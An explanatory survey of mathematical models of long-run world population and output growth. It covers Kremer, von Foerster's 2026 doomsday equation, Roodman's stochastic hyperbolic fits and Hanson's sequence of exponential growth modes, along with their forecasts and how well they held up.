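Kremer built on a model that the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988, in which growth also speeds up but never reaches a singularity. As in Ord's example of such growth, the growth rates depend on logarithms, here of population and technology, so each doubling of size adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. Roodman notes that this produces double exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, and that Kremer brought the singularity back by using powers instead of logarithms. Both models can describe an accelerating past, so past acceleration alone is not evidence that growth was heading for infinity at some date.

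Ord gives the general condition. Suppose a quantity A increases by f(A) a year, where f is any function that stays above zero. A small gain dA then takes dA/f(A) years, and the time needed to climb from a starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of all those small amounts of time:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

A singularity occurs if and only if this total is finite. The table applies this test to four cases, each of which starts at size 2 and takes 100 years to double for the first time.

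| Growth rate is proportional to | First four doublings, in years | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it is constant) | 100, 100, 100, 100 | Never |
| Logarithm of size | 100, 58, 42, 32 | Never |
| Square of the logarithm | 100, 33, 17, 10 | 200 years |
| Size (B = 1) | 100, 50, 25, 12.5 | 200 years |

In the second row, each doubling takes less time than the last, but the times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite. The third row has a singularity, although its growth rate eventually rises more slowly than any power of size. Early on, it grows faster than the hyperbola in the row below.

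All four cases treat the feedback as instantaneous. Ord, writing about AI systems that help to build their successors, shows that delays can rule out a singularity. If each cycle of a feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period, so there can be no singularity however large the gain from each cycle. A singularity requires cycles to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, with gains that still add up without limit. The loop between population and ideas has a minimum cycle time because a child takes years to grow up and invent anything. Kremer's equation has a singularity partly because he assumed that population adjusts immediately.

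### How the feedback broke

World population grew by about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, faster than in any other period in Kremer's table. Between 1960 and 1980 it rose by almost half, from 3.0 to 4.45 billion. With B at 1, its growth rate should have risen by half as well, to about 3 per cent. Instead, the rate fell to 1.8 per cent in the 1980s, and by 2020, when Roodman wrote, it was about 1 per cent.

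The cause was the demographic transition, in which death rates fall and birth rates later follow. Galor (2012), in *Fertility and Growth*, dates its spread across the world from the end of the nineteenth century. Worldwide, women averaged 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations estimates that Roodman cites. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself. The UN's 2019 figures, which Jones uses, put the United States at 1.8, China at 1.7, Germany at 1.6, Japan at 1.4, and Italy and Spain at 1.3.

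Kremer's fuller model produces a break of this kind without any outside shock. In it, population adjusts to income at a limited speed. Income per person stays constant only if population grows fast enough to absorb each improvement in technology. As improvements come faster, population must grow faster too, and in a poor society it does so only if people are better off, so income creeps upwards. Eventually population cannot grow fast enough to keep up, and income per person takes off. If richer parents have fewer children, population growth then declines while incomes rise even faster. Kremer took this link between income and fertility from other theory and evidence, so his model shows how falling fertility affects the feedback but not why fertility falls.

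He also left out changes in institutions. Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001) combines the feedback between people and ideas with rules that reward innovation, such as property rights. It identifies improvements in those rules as a second central cause of the rise in living standards.

Galor and Weil explain the fall in fertility with a model in which two regimes follow the Malthusian one. In the first, the post-Malthusian regime, technology improves faster and population growth absorbs only part of the extra output, so both population and income rise. In the second, the modern regime, population growth is moderate or negative and income rises quickly.

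Education drives the last change. Rapid technological progress unsettles established ways of working and raises the return to schooling, so parents choose to have fewer children and spend more on each. Roodman points out that this effect depends on the speed of technological change rather than the level of technology, which ties the decline in fertility to the acceleration that came before it. Technology in the model depends on people's education as well as their number, so discovery can continue to speed up for a time after population growth slows. In *Unified Growth Theory*, Galor (2005) presents this as one of a family of models that try to explain stagnation, modern growth and the transition between them in a single framework, which earlier growth models could not do.

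Economists have proposed several other causes. When wages rise, parents give up more income for the time they spend on children. Women's pay may have risen relative to men's, which increases the lost income further because women do most of the childcare. Support between generations may also have changed, so that parents gain less from having many children. Galor has compared the theories with the evidence and, as Roodman reports, considers the demand for education the main cause.

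Any of these causes would break the link from output to population, but they differ in what could restore it. Jones mentions research suggesting that fertility might recover as the status of women improves. He also notes that high-fertility groups might make up a growing share of the population, such as ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, whose fertility has been above seven children per woman in recent decades. Neither change would by itself restore Kremer's loop, which requires population to keep growing faster as technology improves.

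### What happens if population shrinks

With a constant population, living standards can rise without limit under both the simple idea production function and the one in which ideas get harder to find, though ever more slowly under the second. Jones finds that if the population instead shrinks by a constant percentage each year, living standards approach a ceiling while the population falls towards zero. He calls this the Empty Planet result.

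The reason is easiest to see when φ is 1, because the growth rate of technology is then proportional to population. If population falls by 1 per cent a year forever, the person-years still to be lived total only 100 times the present population. Technology will therefore grow only as much in all future years as it would in one century at today's growth rate. If income per person is now growing at 1 per cent a year, it will level off at about 2.7 times its present level.

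If ideas get harder to find, the ceiling is much lower. With values based on Bloom and colleagues' estimates, and the same starting rates of 1 per cent, income levels off 60 to 90 per cent above its present level. Technology gets halfway to its ceiling in roughly 85 to 133 years.

The calculation assumes that population keeps falling at the same rate and that only people find ideas, which AI might change. Jones also studies a version in which families choose how many children to have. Parents in this version don't consider how their children's ideas will benefit everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. A society that corrects this early enough can return to lasting growth in both population and income. If it waits too long, its population may keep shrinking toward zero even under the best policy from then on.

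## Fits of a single accelerating curve

The feedback between population and ideas implies that world population should follow a hyperbola. Researchers can test this by fitting one to historical figures, which gives an estimate of B and a date for the singularity. The best-known of these dates, 13 November 2026, has passed.

### The doomsday equation

Biologists in 1960 usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth until its size levels off, as with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that a species able to communicate might be different. People can form coalitions, until all of humanity is in effect one player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may play better. So they assumed that the growth rate rises with population.

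To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from others. The curve that fitted best was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a B of 1.01, almost exactly the value in the simple version of Kremer's model. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent. The stated error on the date was plus or minus 5.5 years, a range from mid-2021 to mid-2032.

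The choice of 13 November was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in a quote in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). Roodman suspects that the three authors chose the date somewhat informally and then fitted the rest of the curve around it, which would have made the fit much easier to calculate with a slide rule.

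Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated how accurately earlier generations could have predicted the date from the population estimates of their own time. Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Von Foerster's group thought their own prediction was accurate to within about ten years, because they had to extend the curve only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. That percentage is misleading, because the curve doubles infinitely many times in those 68 years and therefore grows far more than in the two millennia before them.

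### How the prediction turned out

The table compares the equation with the population figures Roodman compiled. The last two columns give average yearly growth from each date to the next.

| Year | Equation, billions | Actual, billions | Growth in equation | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.04 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.44 | 2.4% | 1.7% |
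| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.27 | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.08 | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.87 | 8.7% | 1.2% |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.62 | | |

Actual population was ahead of the equation's prediction until the early 1990s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter around 1993, halfway to doomsday. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts population still ahead of the prediction in 1994. In Roodman's figures, population fell below the prediction between those years.

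Population growth fell below the curve's growth rate about twenty years before total population fell below the curve. Population was already 9 per cent above the curve in 1960 and grew faster than the curve through the 1960s, and this lead hid the slowdown until the 1990s. Anyone comparing totals in 1990 would have judged the equation a success, although by then it predicted growth about twice as fast as the actual rate.

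Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that under the equation, population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The equation gives about 205 billion people at the start of 2026, when the true figure is a little over 8 billion. Even with the singularity moved to the latest date within the stated margin of error and the other constants unchanged, the equation gives 13.7 billion people for 2019, which is still far too high.

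The curve had matched two thousand years of estimates to within about 7 per cent, but it went wrong almost immediately after publication. Its close fit to past estimates was no indication that birth rates were about to fall.

### A forecast or a warning

Javier Birchenall's *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, published in *Science* in 2026, looks back at von Foerster's "doomsday" paper. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) says that Birchenall fairly describes the paper's method, early successes and eventual failure, but misses that it was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, says von Foerster wanted to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that adapts, and to urge people to act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

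The paper's text largely supports this. The prediction is conditional on population growing as it had in the previous two millennia. The closing pages call for a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population, which would mean halving the birth rate to a little over two children per family. The three authors mention proposals such as heavy taxes on larger families. But they didn't think the trend was about to stop by itself. They were confident that technology would keep feeding the growing population for at least three more generations, and wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. The paper is best read as a serious extrapolation used as a warning. Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960), which appeared two weeks later, left the condition out of its headline.

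The birth rate has since fallen to roughly half its 1960 level, as Shendruk notes, which is about the cut that von Foerster and colleagues called for. They had expected such a cut to require a control system that would be extremely hard to set up. Cohen criticizes them for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children.

### Kremer's regression

A curve drawn through population totals can look good even when it describes growth badly, as the years to 1990 showed. Kremer used a harder test, measuring how well the population at the start of each interval between estimates explained the growth rate over that interval. Roodman reports two of Kremer's estimates of B: 1.03, and 1.22 (standard error 0.11) for the series ending in 1960.

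Kremer allowed for chance by adding a random error to the growth rate of each interval. Roodman objects that this is inconsistent, because in a hyperbolic process a shock changes all the growth that follows. If B is 1 and a population is growing at 1 per cent a year, it would reach its singularity in 100 years, and after 80 years it would be 5 times its initial size. If a shock made the population 10 per cent larger at the start, after 80 years it would be 9.2 times its size before the shock. If the shock made it 10 per cent smaller, it would be 3.2 times that size. Under exponential growth, the population would still be just 10 per cent larger or smaller than it would have been without the shock.

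An error term that is right for five-year intervals is wrong for ten-year intervals, because a shock in the first five years affects growth in the next five. Kremer's intervals range from a few years to 700,000 years. Over long intervals, the distribution of possible outcomes should be skewed, with a small chance of enormous growth, which a simple additive error term doesn't capture.

Roodman measured how much this matters by simulating histories in which B was 0.55 and estimating B from each with both methods. Estimates by Kremer's method had a standard deviation of 0.136, against 0.05 for Roodman's, and were too high by only 0.02 on average. The simulated histories came from Roodman's model, which favours his method, but even so the main drawback of Kremer's method was lower precision. The difference in method can't explain why Roodman's estimate of B for population, 0.56, is about half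 of Kremer's 1.03. The more likely reason is that they used different periods. Roodman starts in 10,000 BC instead of a million years ago, and he includes three more decades of slowing population growth.

### Roodman's model

Roodman builds chance into the growth process itself. His model starts with world output in 10,000 BC. In each instant, people reinvest some of that output, which adds to it at a rate that depends on its size, while a little is lost to depreciation. A random shock then pushes output up or down. The next instant starts from wherever the shock left it, so a lucky century speeds up the centuries after it. In symbols,

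dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is output, dt is an instant of time, and δ is the depreciation rate, which is negative. dW is the random shock, and σ sets its typical size. Without depreciation and shocks, the equation reduces to the earlier one, in which output grows at the rate s × Y^B.

Each run of the model from the same starting point gives a different history. Someone might invent the wheel a thousand years early in one run, and a plague might delay it in another. Together, the runs give a probability distribution for output at every date. To fit the model, Roodman looked for the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the actual series most probable, calculating the probability of each figure given the one before it. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones because they are so uncertain.

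The mathematics comes from finance, where economists use similar equations to price stock options. Roodman's equations have exact solutions only because he tied the size of the shocks to B. He acknowledges that this may lead him to misjudge how random economic history has been.

### When the fitted curves explode

Roodman's paper, dated June 2020 and posted on a preprint server in May 2026, uses data through 2019. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In simulations that start from 2019 output, the median year in which output reaches infinity is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. A statistical test firmly rejects a constant exponential growth rate since 10,000 BC.

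| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BC, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Output since 10,000 BC, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| Output since 1 million BC, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Output since 1 million BC, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Population since 10,000 BC | 0.56 | 2175 |
| Output from 10,000 BC to 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
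| De Long's output series, 10,000 BC to 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Using yearly figures after 1950, instead of figures at ten-year intervals, delays the projected explosion by 26 years. Roodman prefers the ten-year intervals because yearly output falls below its trend in recessions and then recovers, and his model would wrongly treat some of that movement as weak long-run growth. He also prefers to start in 10,000 BC, since the older figures are mostly conjecture and describe people who lived before fully developed language. He calls his preference for this combination mild.

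The fits that end in 2000 show how the forecast changes as time passes. With Roodman's own figures, the median explosion was 31 years away when the data ended in 2000 and 28 years away when they ended in 2019. The predicted wait fell by only three years over those nineteen years because growth was slower than the curve required. With De Long's figures, the median year has already passed. This alone doesn't refute the fit, since by definition half of its simulated futures explode later, but output in 2022 was nowhere near an explosion.

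Von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to population, which later departed from the curve. Roodman chose output instead because he thinks it better indicates a society's capacity to innovate. Output growth has also slowed less than population growth. There are good reasons for using output, but Roodman chose it after the population curve had failed. A fit to population that includes the data since that failure puts the explosion well into the next century.

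### Where the model fits badly

Roodman checks his model by finding where each actual figure falls in the range that the model predicted from the previous figure. If the model is right, these rankings should be spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and one ranking shouldn't help predict the next. All four of his main fits to output fail the second requirement. The two that use yearly figures also fail the first, while the two that use ten-yearly figures pass it, though perhaps only because they have too few observations to reveal a problem.

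Roodman's model underpredicts output during the industrial surge and overpredicts it in recent decades. When Roodman fits the model only to data up to 1700 and uses it to predict 1820, actual output is at the 95th percentile of the predicted distribution. Output in 1870 and 1913 is also above the 90th percentile, even though each prediction uses all the earlier data. The industrial surge was therefore too large to be ordinary chance variation under the model. In the fit to the whole series, output's percentile falls at each date from 1960 onwards, and when Roodman predicts each date only from earlier data, the four percentiles since 1990 are all low.

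The mismatch is easier to see without the random shocks. The middle column below gives the growth rate that Roodman's preferred estimates imply for an economy the size of the world's at the start of each period.

| Period | Growth rate implied by the fit | Actual average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
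| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

In the 1960s the world economy grew much faster than the curve implied, but the curve's growth rate later overtook the actual one. For an economy the size of the world's in 2019, the curve implies growth of about 7 per cent a year, roughly twice the recent pace. The forecast of 2047 therefore assumes that growth will jump to that rate almost at once and then keep accelerating.

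Growth may have stopped accelerating because research has become less productive. Roodman gives a formula that links B to the effect of existing technology on the yield of research spending. With B at 0.55, the yield stays about the same or rises slightly as technology improves. In his American data, however, the yield falls to an eighth of its previous level each time technology doubles, which implies a B of only about 0.15. Growth would still accelerate at that value, but much more slowly, with each doubling of output taking 90 per cent as long as the last, compared with 68 per cent at 0.55. Even 0.15 may be too high, because the formula assumes that every input still responds to output, and population no longer does.

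Roodman thinks the slowdown may be permanent or may be a pause of a century or so, and notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. His own series contains a long slowdown between 4000 BC and AD 1000. Output rose about 42-fold over that period, but it grew by 0.04 per cent a year in the last thousand years, compared with 0.07 per cent in the first thousand. If those rough figures are right, growth can fail to accelerate while output doubles more than five times, and then pick up again. Output has doubled just over three times since 1960.

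The model fits income per person much worse than total output. World income per person barely changed for thousands of years and then rose steeply, and the model can match the steep rise only with very strong feedback (a B of 1.7), which should have caused an explosion early on. When Roodman runs the fitted model from 10,000 BC, the median history reaches infinity by about 6800 BC. For income in France, which he uses to represent the most productive economies, the median explosion comes by about 6600 BC. He had expected a poor fit, because people reinvest output, not output per person. Still, the results show that the smooth curve for output combines two very different histories, a long one of growing population and a short one of rising income.

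Extending the output series back a million years causes the opposite problem. The fitted model gives the tiny economy of that time a 98 per cent chance of never taking off, and growth took off in only one of 99 simulated histories. Roodman sees two possible explanations. Perhaps humanity was extremely lucky, and only the lucky histories contain anyone to write about them. Or the model leaves out something important, as he says it surely does. One omission is the Malthusian link between income and population, which would have helped keep small populations from dwindling away.

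### Infinity as a sign of instability

Roodman takes the infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable and might someday surge, collapse or do some of each. If the long-run pattern continues, he thinks another economic explosion is likely, with AI as its most plausible cause. But he takes equally seriously the possibility that growth destroys something it depends on.

He illustrates this with a simulation of the model economy that exploded around 1800 in his earlier run. Natural resources were fixed in that run, but here they renew themselves at 0.1 per cent a year, and each unit of output uses up a hundredth of a unit of them. At first the economy is so small that resources build up, which brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. As output shoots up, it consumes resources faster than they can recover, until they run out and output falls to zero.

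The simulation accelerates in much the same way as other accelerating models but never reaches infinity. This answers the common objection that such models must be wrong because they predict something impossible. The collapse is complete partly because Roodman calculates output by multiplying the inputs together, so output is zero if any input is zero, even though resources have a weight of only 0.1. He also fixes the damage done by each unit of output, so people in the model can't switch to cleaner energy or use less as resources run short. He hopes the scenario is unrealistic for that reason.

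## Fits of a sequence of exponential modes and what they forecast

Hanson fits the long record of world output with a few constant growth rates instead of one rate that rises with the size of the economy. He posted his paper in 1998 and revised it several times in 2000, changing some of the numbers. The numbers below come from the May 2000 version unless otherwise noted. In it, Hanson uses 54 estimates of output over two million years, from De Long's adjusted series with two newer population figures for prehistory. He measures output by the number of people it could support at subsistence level.

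### A sum of exponentials

Hanson's first model adds together several economies, each growing at its own constant rate. He chose the starting sizes and doubling times that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of output. The model fit visibly worse with three economies than with four.

| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became the largest term | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings of output it added |
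|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size (for comparison) | 34 million years | 550 million BC | | about 16 |
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 148 | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 267 | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 3.9 | more than 6.3 |

The 58-year term has no natural interpretation. Hanson thinks it appears only because the change from farming to industry was more gradual than a simple sum of two exponentials allows.

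Roodman points out that, taken literally, the model implies the growth behind every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors. The industrial term halves every 15 years going back in time, so before about 1400 it is smaller than the output of a single person and can't describe any real economic activity.

### Letting modes compete or cooperate

Hanson prefers a second model, which replaces the sum with a form that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES). If X is the old mode and Z the new one, total output is

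Y = (X^a + Z^a)^(1/a)

The exponent a determines how abruptly growth changes when the new mode overtakes the old. The overall growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the new mode's weight is Z^a / (X^a + Z^a). If a is 1, output is the sum of the two modes. If a is very large, output equals whichever mode is larger, so growth jumps to the new rate when Z passes X. As a approaches 0, both weights stay close to a half however large Z becomes, so the transition never finishes.

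In economic terms, a value above 1 means that the new mode mostly replaces the old one, as when farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour. A value below 1 means that the two modes make each other more useful. For example, better farming freed workers for industry, and industry improved farm technology.

| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became the largest term | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings of output it added | Value of a |
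|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size (for comparison) | 34 million years | 550 million BC | | about 16 | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 | 8.9 | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

With these values, growth takes about 2,400 years to move from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way between the forager rate and the farming rate. The same part of the change from farming to industry lasts from about 1800 to about 2230. The world economy has therefore never reached the 6.3-year doubling time, and under the model it would not come close for another two centuries.

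Both models have eight adjustable parameters, and they fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 per cent for the sum and 1.7 per cent for the CES form. The early figures are too uncertain for us to choose between the models based on such a small difference.

The date of 2020 puzzled early readers. In *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hal Finney (2000) asked whether farming could still outweigh industry, and thought a doubling time of 15 years or more was more believable than 6.3. Hanson replied that growth halfway through a transition is only half its final rate, so the 15-year doubling time of recent decades was consistent with the model. He adds in the May text that much of the economy outside farming would have to count as part of the old mode.

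But the two terms, X and Z, can't be read as parts of the economy, because when they are equal and a is 0.094, the formula makes total output about 1,600 times as large as either. Statistics on the size of farming and industry therefore can't confirm or refute the date.

### The next doubling time

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that its speed-up will resemble earlier ones. Under the preferred fit, the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Dividing this by 144, the speed-up from farming to industry, gives a doubling time of 2.3 weeks for the next mode. Using the speed-up from foraging to farming instead gives 1.3 weeks, and using the one from brain growth to foraging gives 2.2 weeks. Hanson calls this a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate.

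The sum of exponentials gives a much wider range. It starts from a doubling time of 15 years, and its four speed-ups give forecasts of about three weeks, five weeks, one year and four years. The two longer forecasts depend on the 58-year term, the only term without an interpretation. So two models that fit the same data about equally well can give forecasts that differ by a factor of more than 100.

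The next transition would also be abrupt, even with the same a as the last one, because the time a transition takes also depends on the gap between the two growth rates, which here would be enormous. In Hanson's illustration, the change first becomes noticeable in 2041, when the growth rate is 6 per cent higher than before (for example, 5.3 per cent a year instead of 5). By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

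Hanson suggests that faster modes did not start earlier because each may require an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology. Since a new mode starts small, he looked for activities that were already growing at the industrial rate before industry dominated. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. He takes this as weak evidence that a new way of creating and spreading knowledge drove industrial growth. For the next mode, he points to computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years for decades. This is suggestive at best because, as he says, activities that grow much faster than the economy almost always slow down once the economy's size limits them.

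### The date of the next transition

Hanson's timing forecast assumes that modes last for similar numbers of doublings. In the preferred fit, output doubled 8.9 times during foraging and 7.6 times during farming. Industry reached 7.6 doublings by 1976 and 8.9 by 1996, so the fit gives those two dates for the next mode. The sum of exponentials gives 1963, 2032 and 2066. Three of the five dates were already wrong when Hanson wrote, because they had passed without a new mode.

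Other assumptions give later dates. If industry lasts for as many doublings as the growth of animal brains, the preferred fit gives 2072 and the sum gives 2162. Hanson also tried counting how many times each mode doubled while it was the largest, instead of how much it added to output. This gives 2067 based on farming, 2075 based on foraging, and 2120 based on brains. His conclusion that a transition is likely within a century depends on both these alternatives and the original rule.

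Metaculus' *Phase transitions and AGI*, an essay for a contest on the forecasting site, uses the same two durations to calculate probabilities. It assumes that a mode has a constant but unknown chance of ending with each doubling. Foraging and farming lasted 8.9 and 7.5 doublings, and industry has lasted about 10 so far, which makes 26.4 in all. With a standard prior for the unknown chance, the probability that industry lasts for more than x further doublings is

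(26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

The probability that it ends within two doublings, or about 38 years at the recent pace, is then 14 per cent. The essay gives a median of about seven more doublings, but that assumes a fixed 10 per cent chance of ending per doubling. The formula, which allows for uncertainty about that chance, gives a median of about eleven.

The essay also tries a distribution that makes very long modes more likely. This lowers the chance of a transition within two doublings to about 5 per cent and puts the median wait at roughly 175 more doublings. The essay rejects this version because so much growth may be physically impossible. That physical objection is sensible, but the two past durations alone can't rule the distribution out.

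The essay argues that steady growth now is weak evidence against a coming transition, because past transitions gave less than half a doubling time of warning, which would be under a decade at today's growth rate. If a transition comes within about a century, the essay estimates a 65 per cent chance that AI will be the cause. It leaves the other 35 per cent for technologies that nobody can yet foresee, since industry did not stand out as fast-growing in 1400.

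### Checks against actual growth

Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next hundred years. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and in his data it grew 37-fold. The preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition at 2060 instead of 2020. It estimated a final doubling time of 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data. Hanson concludes that the models estimate growth rates more reliably than dates.

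The 35-fold forecast is impressive, although Hanson chose the number of terms after seeing the twentieth century. The model he prefers also did worse, which counts against his preference. The close match between 6.4 and 6.3 years shows that the estimate is stable, but not that growth will ever reach that speed.

Growth since 2000 is a cleaner test because Hanson had not seen those data. Roodman's figures use standard measures of output, while Hanson's data include De Long's extra allowance for new goods. That allowance adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth if it is spread evenly over the two centuries before 2000. The third row below extends it to 2019.

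| | Growth in output, 2000–2019 | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred fit | 2.7-fold | 13 years |
| Sum of exponentials | 2.4-fold | 15 years |
| Actual, with the allowance for new goods | 2.3-fold | 16 years |
| Actual, standard measure | 2.0-fold | 19 years |

The sum of exponentials again did better. The preferred fit also wrongly shows the growth rate rising from 5.0 per cent in 2000 to 5.5 per cent in 2020, when actual growth was slightly slower in the 2010s than in the 2000s. World Bank figures quoted in the discussion of *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* make the latest doubling even longer, from 1997 to 2021. Two decades are too short to refute a transition that lasts four centuries, but they provide no evidence that the doubling time is approaching 6.3 years.

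Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Phase transitions and AGI* raised the same difficulty, noting that Hanson's model implies that growth is accelerating towards about 12 per cent a year. One had tried such fits and found that they gave very different parameters for each population and predicted poorly a century ahead. The essay's author defended the idea of distinct modes but not Hanson's exact curve. In the author's view, the curve puts the industrial transition as late as 2020 because industrialisation began in Britain and the Netherlands and reached other countries much later.

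The forecasting rule can also be tested on the last transition, from farming to industry. A forecaster who knew only the speed-up from foraging to farming would have divided farming's doubling time of 909 years by that speed-up, a factor of 246, and expected industrial output to double every 3.7 years. Three centuries later, the actual doubling time is about five times as long. The forecaster would also have expected farming to add 8.9 doublings, as foraging did, but it added only 7.6. At 909 years per doubling, the forecast would have been nearly 1,200 years too late.

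### What two or three transitions can show

According to Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, the main difficulty is guessing the size of the next jump. A range based on so few past speed-ups is very wide, even though they look remarkably similar. One standard calculation treats the logarithms of the speed-ups as random draws from a single bell curve and finds the range that should contain the next draw 95 per cent of the time. A speed-up factor below 1 would mean that the next mode grows more slowly than the current one.

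| Speed-ups counted | Factors | 95% range for the next factor |
|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry, preferred fit | 246, 144 | 0.5 to 70,000 |
| The same, plus brains to foraging | 152, 246, 144 | 40 to 760 |
| Preferred form, March 2000 version | 10.5, 143, 144 | 0.03 to 110,000 |
| All four in the sum of exponentials | 148, 267, 15, 3.9 | 0.03 to 44,000 |

Based on only the two human transitions, the next doubling time could be anywhere from twelve years to less than an hour. Adding brain growth narrows the range to between three days and eight weeks. The forecast's apparent precision therefore depends almost entirely on whether brain growth belongs in the series.

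The case for including brain growth is weak. Hanson starts from estimates that the mass of the largest animal doubled every 70 million years and that the ratio of brain volume to the 2/3 power of body volume doubled every 50 million, which together imply that the largest brain doubled about every 34 million years. But the size of the largest brain is a different kind of quantity from a species' total output, and Hanson acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable. He includes brain growth because an economy of human-like creatures had to wait for a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. That makes large brains a precondition for the forager economy, not an earlier, slower version of it.

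The paper's history gives another reason for caution. In March 2000, when Hanson still used the older prehistoric population figures, his preferred form had an extra early mode with a doubling time of 1,367,000 years, followed by one of 130,000 years, a speed-up of only about tenfold. After he replaced those figures, the extra mode disappeared and brain growth became the earliest entry. Hanson wrote in the abstract he posted that April that each mode grew over a hundred times faster than its predecessor "if we count" animal brains. If the extra mode had remained, dividing 6.3 years by its speed-up would have given a doubling time of about seven months.

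The other boundaries also matter. The Metaculus essay notes that the forager mode may have begun around 200,000 BC instead of two million BC. The population would then have doubled about every 22,000 years as it grew from 10,000 to 4 million, and farming would have sped up growth by a factor of 24 instead of about 250. With the essay's rough figure of 10,000 years per doubling, the factor would be 11.

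The industrial transition can also be split in two. Outside the Beltway's *A bullish view of AI that's not so bullish* quotes The Economist as putting world growth at 0.1 per cent a year in the 17 centuries before 1700 and 0.5 per cent between 1700 and 1820. Treating those 120 years as a separate mode gives a fivefold speed-up, then a sevenfold one to the 3.7 per cent of recent decades. Another speed-up of either size would cut today's 19-year doubling time to about three or four years, rather than a few weeks.

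### Later versions and defences

Hanson's forecasts varied as he revised the fits. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) forecast a new mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. By March 2000, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson 2000), he was predicting a doubling time of "weeks, not years" within a century. In the abstract of a later revision, he changed this to "days, not years", but wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" it.

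In 2008 he restated the argument for a general audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He put the present doubling time at about 15 years and the two human speed-ups at factors of 250 and 60, and predicted that output would soon double every week to every month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His predicted range is roughly what the earlier doubling time of 6.3 years would give.

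Hanson also wrote in 2008 that the next transition seemed overdue, since foraging had lasted nine doublings, farming seven and industry ten so far. He suggested a date around 2075 if industry were to last sixteen doublings, as brain growth did. Six more doublings at 15 years each would take until about 2098, so the 2075 date requires growth to speed up in the meantime, as it does in his preferred fit.

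In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later blog post, Hanson says the model can also be tested on prehistory. It implies that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago. He cites finds suggesting that complex tools and settled life began early. But this prediction fits poorly with his own earlier estimates, in which most of the change to farming took about 2,400 years and was much sharper than the change to industry. A smooth rise over 95,000 years would require a far lower value of *a* than 2.4. In the post, Hanson forecasts that within a century or so the economy will change to doubling every month or faster, and that the change itself will take less than five years.

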